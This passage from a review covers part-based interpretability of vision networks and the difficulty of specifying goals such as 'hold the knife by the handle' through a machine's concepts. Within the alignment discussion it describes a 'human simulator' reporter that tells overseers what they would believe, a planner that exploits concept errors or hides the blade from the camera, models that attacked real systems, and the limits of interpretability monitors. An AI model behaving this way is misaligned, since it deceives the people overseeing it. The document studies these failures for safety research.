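To avoid this mixing, the same researchers built the bird classifier described at the start, which identifies species from parts it finds itself. It passes the patches of each of its six parts through DINOv2 separately, then compares each part with a learned reference for the same part of every species. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities, plus terms for pairs of parts. Each term depends only on the pixels of its own part or pair. Processing the parts separately lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with a version that has the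 same parts but uses ordinary attention across the whole image.

In the swap test, the researchers replaced one part of a correctly classified bird with the same part from the species the classifier ranked second. They made 1,040 swaps on 200 pictures, using only the terms for single parts. In a separate test on 2,000 pictures, they replaced every pixel of every part with the average colour but kept the division into parts. This removed the birds' colours and markings and left the shape and layout of the parts. The table gives the results of both tests in per cent.

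| Result | Isolated parts | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped part favours the new species | 64.7 | 11.3 |
| Swapped part still favours the original species | 3.1 | 86.3 |
| Whole answer changes to the new species | 17.2 | 5.7 |
| Original explanation, with one term exchanged, predicts the new answer | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Correct species from shape and layout alone (chance 0.5) | 0.7 | 37.5 |

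With full attention, a replacement wing still counts as evidence for the original bird's species in 86.3 per cent of swaps. The network computes the wing's feature in the context of the original head and body, and that context usually outweighs the wing. With isolated parts, the wing mostly counts as evidence for the species it came from. The figure of 100 per cent is a consequence of the design, because a swap can change only one term of the sum. For the same reason, someone could predict the effect of a swap without running the network again.

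Most single swaps left the answer unchanged even in the isolated classifier, because the other five parts still supported the original species. In a smaller test on 60 pictures, which also included the terms for pairs, swapping one part changed the answer to the second-ranked species in 14 per cent of cases, while removing one part changed it in only 2 per cent. Swapping parts in order of their contribution produced the new species for 97 per cent of the pictures, after 1.4 parts on average. In a version with ten parts, the classifier identified a Brewer's blackbird as a red-winged blackbird after its wing was swapped for a red-winged blackbird's, which has a red shoulder patch.

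When each part was filled with a flat colour, which kept its shape and position but removed its original colours and markings, the isolated classifier named only 0.7 per cent of the birds correctly. It therefore gets almost nothing from the outlines of parts, and the evidence it credits to a part comes from the colours and markings inside. It could not use the layout, because it processes each part as if it were at the centre of the image. The full-attention version, which could combine the outlines and positions of parts across the image, named 37.5 per cent correctly. Some of this accuracy may also come from the habitat or from bits of the bird that the division into parts had missed, because the edit apparently left the background in place. In either case, an explanation that divides the credit among the head, wings and tail would be wrong, because their colours and markings were gone.

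The isolated classifier's guarantee applies only after the parts have been chosen, and the step that chooses them uses the whole image. When the researchers painted over a part and let the system find the parts again, the rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of painting over it fell from 0.93 to 0.62 for the isolated classifier and from 0.37 to 0.06 for the full-attention version. Replacing a bird's background with one from another picture changed 21.5 per cent of the isolated classifier's answers, mostly because the system then cropped the image or outlined the bird differently.

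These results come from a classifier designed to decide by parts. They show that a network can name birds accurately from separate parts, but they don't show that ordinary training teaches networks to do this. The full-attention version is closer to an ordinary transformer, and its answers depended much less on what any one part looked like.

### Dictionary entries with distant causes

Labeling dictionary entries by the patches where they are most active raises the same problem. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* instead looks for the patches that cause the activity. The method traces an entry's activation at one patch back through CLIP's layers and assigns each patch of the original image a share of it.

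A label that names one part can hide the fact that an entry depends on several. One entry, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor in the background, so someone who looked only at that patch might have named it "floor". The trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the entry responded only when pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another entry seemed to stand for an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better.

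To check the traces, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches of the original, beginning with those the trace ranked highest. The entry's activation recovered faster than when they began with the patches where the entry had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 entries in each layer by hand. Entries whose cause lay outside the region where they were active were rare in the early layers and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. The count depends on the researchers' judgement, but it suggests that the active region is a reasonable guide to the cause for most entries.

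Knowing what activates an entry doesn't show whether the entry affects the network's answer. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers blurred the regions where selected entries of an aircraft classifier were active. This reduced the evidence for the correct aircraft more than blurring random regions did, especially when they also blurred the surrounding patches. However, blurring a region also removes things the entry doesn't represent. The paper concludes that single entries don't necessarily decide the answer on their own and only partly match the parts people define.

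Changing the entries themselves tests this more directly. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, did this for icons of abstract ideas, such as "angry". They used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but approximate what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing its features. In CLIP and DINO, entries for concrete things such as fire or a face came before the abstract concept, and interventions indicated that the networks use these entries to reach that concept. This is evidence that recognisable entries can have a causal role, though most of the concrete concepts in the examples are whole objects or colours, not parts.

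### What a heat map over a part establishes

A heat map colours each region of a photograph according to its calculated contribution to a network's answer. Whether colour on a bicycle's wheel means that the network recognised the bicycle by its wheel depends first on the method used to calculate that contribution.

Some maps show how much late patch features contribute to the score. Such a map shows that the features at the wheel's position raised the score, but the evidence in those features may have come from the frame or the road. For the existing classifiers in *Keeping Parts Honest*, a region's claimed contribution had a rank correlation of at most 0.34 with the effect of removing it. In medicine, a misleading map could hide a serious mistake. Aniraj and colleagues tested a transformer trained on chest X-rays. In 53 per cent of cases, the region that best predicted a disease overlapped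 the area that radiologists had marked. Blocking the mixing between regions raised this to 62 per cent.

Other methods trace the classifier's answer back to the original pixels, and their maps can be much better evidence. *AtomEx* compares several of these methods by replacing roughly the highest-ranked quarter of each picture. With the best method, this changed the answer 88 percentage points more often for beagles, and 83 points more often for school buses, than replacing a region of the same shape elsewhere. Replacing a disc in the middle of the picture gave differences of only 24 and 6 points. Whether a map lies on the object is therefore a poor test of its quality, because about 96 per cent of the disc's area fell inside the boxes people had drawn around the beagles, slightly more than for AtomEx's own groups.

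Even an accurate map doesn't show which property of the wheel affects the network's decision. The map would highlight the same place whether the network was responding to the wheel's round outline, the pattern of its spokes or the black of its tyre. Swaps and edits that change one property at a time can distinguish these cases.

A map also doesn't show that the network treats the wheel as a unit. If it did, separating an object into its parts should reduce accuracy less than cutting it into arbitrary pieces. *Keeping Parts Honest* makes this comparison for one bird classifier, which matches patches to stored examples of parts. The classifier was right 56.5 per cent of the time when it had to process its own five parts separately, and 64.3 per cent when the same patches were divided into five compact pieces by position alone. Separating the classifier's own parts therefore reduced accuracy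 more, though the arbitrary pieces may have had an advantage because they were compact.

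## What shared parts would allow in specifying and checking goals

People state most goals in terms of things and their parts. The rule "Keep your fingers off the blade", for example, can guide a machine only if something in the machine represents a blade. That depends on the machine's ontology, which is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. If the ontology includes blades, an engineer can attach the rule to that concept and check whether the machine follows it. If it doesn't, the engineer has to attach the rule to something that usually accompanies a blade, such as a long strip of shiny metal, and the rule fails when a blade lacks that feature or something else has it.

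### Pointing at things in another model

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the difficulty in general terms. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. Such things are latent variables, which a model uses to explain its observations but never observes directly. A person's values apply to variables in their own model of the world, and a machine's model may have no matching variables. In an extreme case, someone might want ghosts to be happy, which no machine can bring about because nothing in the world corresponds to ghosts. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, the variables in one model correspond to in the world or in another model.

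Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible futures, some of which contain a mass killing in a remote country. People would give a low rank only to the futures in which they noticed the graves, so the AI could learn that killings should stay out of the news. If it asked people to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences. They might also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have with genetic engineering.

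Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree". Trees form a repeating pattern, and examining one gives information about the others, so even an alien would have reason to recognise the pattern. Wheels and handles seem to be concepts of this kind.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treat a closely related problem as one of training. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Its developers train an additional output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training examples are simple situations where people are sure of the answer.

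Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these examples right. A direct translator looks up what the AI's own model contains about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, for example because a thief has tampered with the camera, and the developers wanted a reporter for those cases.

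Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for a simplified version of this problem. The AI reasons with a probabilistic model whose variables correspond in some way to a person's, and the task is to find the correspondence. This can be easy if, for example, a person's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag", and the AI's model has a variable for what is at each point in space. A translator would only have to check the points one by one. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches with no such clean description.

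They also looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator, and found a possible counterexample to each. One was to penalise complicated reporters, since imitating a person's whole model of the world seems more complicated than looking up a few facts. But the translation can become more complicated as the AI's model grows, while the person's model stays the same size. For a large enough AI, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

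A linear probe for wheels is a small reporter in this sense. It trains on annotators' outlines, so it could learn either where the wheel is or where an annotator would draw one. These are the same for a wheel in plain view, but they differ where annotators make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that such mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

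Translation would be much easier if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts on their own. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that most details of a physical system make no difference far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. Convergence means that a wide variety of learning systems use roughly the same summaries.

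Applied to the parts of objects, the hypothesis gives an optimistic argument about goals:

1. The world has joints, in the sense that some ways of dividing it are much more useful for prediction than others, and people's concepts follow them.
2. Networks that learn from enough of the world find the same joints.
3. Human concepts therefore have counterparts inside the networks, and people can write goals that refer to those counterparts.

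Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that the two observations have in common. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if, in addition, either observation alone is enough to determine it. In symbols, the two conditions are

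P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)  and  H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once Alice has seen X₁. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two patches of a bicycle frame. The frame is either red or blue, and each patch may have a scratch, independently of the other. The colour is a natural latent, because either patch reveals it and the patches have nothing else in common. Bob might use a richer variable, such as the colour and the age of the paint, but Alice could still recover the colour from it. If Alice's variable were the colour together with the scratch on the first patch, she might not be able to recover it from Bob's variable, because Bob doesn't need to track that scratch.

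This is because anything both patches reveal is information they share, and all of that has to pass through Bob's variable. The result still roughly holds when there are small errors. If dirt hides the colour of each patch one time in ten, seeing a patch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits about the colour, and knowing Bob's variable still leaves little doubt about it.

But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, and the question about parts is whether they do agree. If a part were defined as a region whose patches share a natural latent, the frame's colour would separate the frame from a black tyre, but a frame painted in two colours would count as two parts.

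### Gaps in the theory

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the earlier theory and found it much less complete than its informal presentation suggested. No theorem showed that learning systems would adopt these abstractions. Some results applied only at infinite distance, although some information, such as the rotation of a gear, matters only nearby. There had also been no major experiments, although Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim.

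Another objection is that the definitions depend on how one describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, one can infer from either particle's position which side the other is on, so the positions share information. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities may share no information. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring regions. His critics doubted that this rules out every reasonable alternative, since physicists often use the centre of mass.

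Wentworth accepted the criticism about infinite distance, which the 2025 theorem largely answers because it applies to finite systems and allows for errors. He also accepted an objection about encoding, which the new theorem doesn't answer. All these results concern how much information one variable contains about another, but that information may not be usable. For example, some cryptographic functions have outputs that fully determine their inputs, but nobody can compute the input from the output in a reasonable time. Bob's concept could similarly determine Alice's without there being any practical way to compute hers from his.

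Randomly rotating a network layer is a milder example, because it loses no information, but far fewer concepts then match single units. An engineer who wants to attach a rule to "wheel" needs the concept in a form that people can find and check.

### The premises tested on parts

The inward creases where solids meet are the best evidence for the claim that the world has natural divisions, because they exist whether or not anyone sees them. The way people divide objects is weaker evidence, because people agree on only a few cuts per object.

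Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the concepts used to specify goals must be roughly discrete as well as useful. A gear's temperature and speed of rotation are both natural quantities, but if every mixture of the two were equally natural, nobody could tell which mixture a person meant. A bicycle wheel is discrete in this sense. When a bottle widens gently from neck to body, however, the neck could end anywhere within several centimetres, so there is a continuous range of possible necks. A rule about necks would have to specify where they end.

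It is more doubtful whether different learners divide the world in the same places. Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is largely the default. They note that children learn words from a few examples, that networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that researchers have successfully merged different networks. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe the evidence as mixed. Convolutional networks often learn similar features, but a 2014 study found some features that didn't recur across networks. A 2023 study of small mathematical tasks found that networks learned different representations even when their design and the order of their training data were the same.

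Recent results for vision are also mixed. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained for different tasks and found that their representations had dissimilar structures. Networks trained to name objects differed most from the rest. These comparisons cover the whole representation, so two networks could still share a concept of wheels while differing in most other ways. But networks also differed in more specific abilities, such as recognising the anagram pictures and telling left parts from right ones. If the world alone determined what networks learn, these differences should be smaller.

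The results on parts follow the same pattern. DINO's features group by body part more than a label-trained transformer's do, and the late layers of VGG-16 show the opposite of the human response to natural cuts. The evidence supports the claim that some kinds of training reliably make some human parts easy to find, which is a weaker claim than convergence.

Even where a part is easy to find, its counterpart in the network may be a poor basis for a rule. Patch features are ambiguous near part boundaries, and some dictionary entries have no everyday name. Features on one part also carry information about others, so a rule attached to a bird's "wing" feature may partly depend on the colour of the head. These problems are tolerable when the aim is to describe a network, but they matter more when a machine will act on the concept.

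### A robot that must hold a knife by its handle

Suppose a kitchen robot has a camera, a vision network and a planner that decides where to grip things. Its owner tells it to hold a knife only by the handle. Specifying this goal requires a concept of "handle" that covers the right part of the knife, even on unfamiliar knives, and that still works when the planner searches for the best grip. Verifying it requires evidence that the robot's choice of grip depends on that concept and that nothing else can override it.

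On many knives the handle is easy to mark off, because the material and the outline both change where the blade begins. A butter knife stamped from one piece of steel may have no such border, and a closed folding knife has its blade inside the handle. People have to decide what the rule means in these cases before they can meaningfully test whether the network divides the knife the same way.

The usual measures of agreement can also give the wrong concept a higher score. For example, suppose a knife has a 12 cm handle and is the same width along its whole length. One network's "handle" covers the whole handle and the first centimetre of the blade, so its IoU with the real handle is 12/13, or 0.92. Another network's "handle" covers only the middle 8 cm of the real one, so its IoU is 8/12, or 0.67. The second network is safer for this rule, because including some of the blade is a much worse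 mistake than leaving out some of the handle.

A concept that gives good results on test photographs can still be wrong for unfamiliar knives. If nearly all the knives in the training photographs have dark handles and bright blades, the network may have learned to pick out the dark end rather than the handle. New photographs from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, but a knife with a steel handle and a black blade would.

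Optimisation makes small errors more serious. Suppose that the planner considers 1,000 possible grips, half of them on the blade, and that the network wrongly accepts five of the blade grips, or 1 per cent. If the planner chose at random among the 505 accepted grips, it would hold the blade about once in a hundred times. But the planner picks the best grip, and if blade grips are steadier because they are closer to the knife's point of balance, it will pick one of the five mistakes every time. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) uses Goodhart's law to argue more generally that an approximation of what people value is almost never good enough once a system optimises for it.

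The planner might also find ways to change what the camera sees, a small version of the tampering in the vault. If it turned the knife so that its own gripper hid the blade, the picture could look more like a safe grip without the grip being any safer.

Even if the network's concept of a handle is perfect, the planner could still not use it, so the engineers have to test what the planner's decisions depend on. They can swap the handle and blade in the camera's picture and check that the planned grip moves with the handle. They can also change the handle's colour, which should not affect the grip, and alter other areas of the same size as a control.

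Passing these tests would show that the planner uses the concept, but something else could still outweigh it. Suppose the planner scores each grip as 4h + u, where h is 1 on the handle and 0 on the blade, and u is a feature that nobody has identified. As long as u stays between 0 and 1, the handle always scores higher and the planner passes every test. But if an unusual reflection raises u to 6 at one point on the blade, that point scores 6 while the handle scores at most 5. To rule this out, the engineers need a limit on the combined effect of everything they have not identified, and no number of successful edits can provide one.

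For a rule this simple, they could avoid the problem by changing the design. One component would outline the handle, and a short program would reject every grip with a contact point outside the outline. The planner could not override the rule, even if no one understood how the planner worked. As with the isolated bird classifier, the guarantee applies only after the system has found the parts, so if the outline is wrong, the robot could still grip something other than the handle.

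### Teaching the network, or learning from it

If ordinary training doesn't produce the right concepts, developers can try to train them in. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for whole objects with a method called AligNet. They used human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people saw three objects and picked the one least like the others, to adjust the features of a SigLIP network until its similarities between objects matched people's more closely. They then used this network as a teacher to label the odd one out in a much larger number of image triplets, and trained other networks to reproduce those labels while staying close to their original weights.

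To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority's choice 36.1 to 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. After the training, the networks matched it 65.7 to 68.6 per cent of the time. Individual people matched the majority of the others 61.9 per cent of the time, so the networks had become better than a typical person at predicting the common answer.

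The training also changed how the networks organised images. Before this training, one network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. The networks also became better at learning a category from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. More human-like concepts therefore need not make a network less useful.

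A similar experiment seems feasible for parts, though AligNet doesn't show that the same approach would work for them. People could choose the odd one out among an intact mug, a mug with its handle pulled away and a mug broken through the middle of the body. Developers could then train a network on those choices. Systems such as the masked part autoencoder show that additional training can bring out much clearer parts from DINOv2's features.

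A network trained on people's judgements also learns their mistakes and disagreements, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that a perfect match may not be desirable. This is a minor problem for the visible handle of a knife, which people seldom get wrong. It is a serious problem when people can't see what matters, because a network trained to agree with them may become a human simulator, which predicts what people would say rather than what is true. The part swaps in the full-attention bird classifier showed that human-like features don't guarantee human-like decisions.

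Alternatively, people could learn the network's concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis in which any general intelligence can learn any natural concept once it becomes relevant, as someone who has never seen snow quickly learns what it is. The evidence from vision is mixed. Fel and colleagues could describe DINOv2's "Elsewhere" entries in a sentence, but people who had seen examples of DisParQ's concepts often failed to recognise them in new images.

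Christiano and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an AI predicts the world with a detailed simulation whose rules might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years to discover. People who could watch the simulation run might work out which pieces of it correspond to familiar things much sooner, perhaps in a few years, and the right answer might seem obvious once they had it. But Christiano and colleagues don't accept this as a solution, because they can't say how people would recognise the right correspondence. If people trained a reporter to help find it, they could end up with a human simulator again.

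The robot needs much less than this. If its network has a concept that covers the handle and the first centimetre of the blade, engineers can measure the region it covers on a few hundred knives and write a rule that keeps the grip at least two centimetres inside that region. The network's concept doesn't have to match a human one as long as it is legible, meaning that people can identify it, state its limits and predict when it will apply.

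### What interpretability can deliver at present

Bounding the effect of everything unnamed would require a nearly complete account of how a model reaches its decisions. For years this was the main aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Such an account has proved difficult to produce. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

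Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less about how they reach their answers. Several have also behaved in unwanted ways, such as attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to those actions.

The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. For one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trained Claude to describe its own internal activity. According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already uses, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

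These tools are reporters in the sense of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, so we must again ask whether their text reflects what the model represents or only what would sound plausible to a reader. Even an imperfect monitor could be useful to the robot's owner if it stopped most bad grips, though it would not show that bad grips can't happen. For the next year or two, safety will probably depend more on monitors and on designs that restrict what a model can do than on proof that it follows a goal for the right reasons.

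### From handles to harm and consent

Most of the goals that people worry about involve concepts less tangible than a handle. For example, a medical robot should not harm its patients or treat them without their consent. Parts are unusually easy concepts to test, because annotators can outline them and researchers can swap them between pictures. No one can outline consent in a picture, because two videos of a patient signing a form could be identical in every pixel even if only one of the patients understood the treatment.

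The conditions for a natural latent help to explain the difference. Any patch of a bicycle frame reveals its colour, but no single observation reveals whether someone has consented. A person may sign under pressure, or look calm while confused. Consent therefore fails the condition that each observation be enough to determine it, so the theorem does not guarantee that another mind's concepts will contain it. Translation may still be possible, but it would need another basis.

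Some kinds of harm are easier to specify than others. A broken bone is a physical fact that many different learners would have reason to represent. Whether a painful but useful treatment counts as harm depends on people's values, which partly reflect human instincts and culture. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that even if human values are not natural abstractions, it would help if AI systems had simple representations of many other human concepts. Developers could then define some kinds of harm using concepts such as injury, even without a single concept that covers every kind.

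Language models may have an advantage over the networks in the experiments on parts, because their training text contains far more information about how people use words like "harm" and "consent". But the same training also encourages a model to predict what people would say, which is how a human simulator works. A model could describe consent perfectly and still act on surface signs of it, much as CLIP and DINO reach the idea "angry" through fire or a face. A decision based on such signs will go wrong when the signs are present without the thing they usually indicate.

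The methods for testing parts carry over to concepts like consent better than the scores do. Just as researchers can swap a bird's wing in an image to test a vision network, they could write pairs of medical cases that differ only in whether the doctor told the patient about a risk, and check whether the model's decision changes. They could also change the wording, the patient's apparent mood or the presence of a signature, none of which should affect the decision if the facts about consent stay the same. People would have to judge the same cases first, because they are likely to disagree about consent more often than about where a handle ends.
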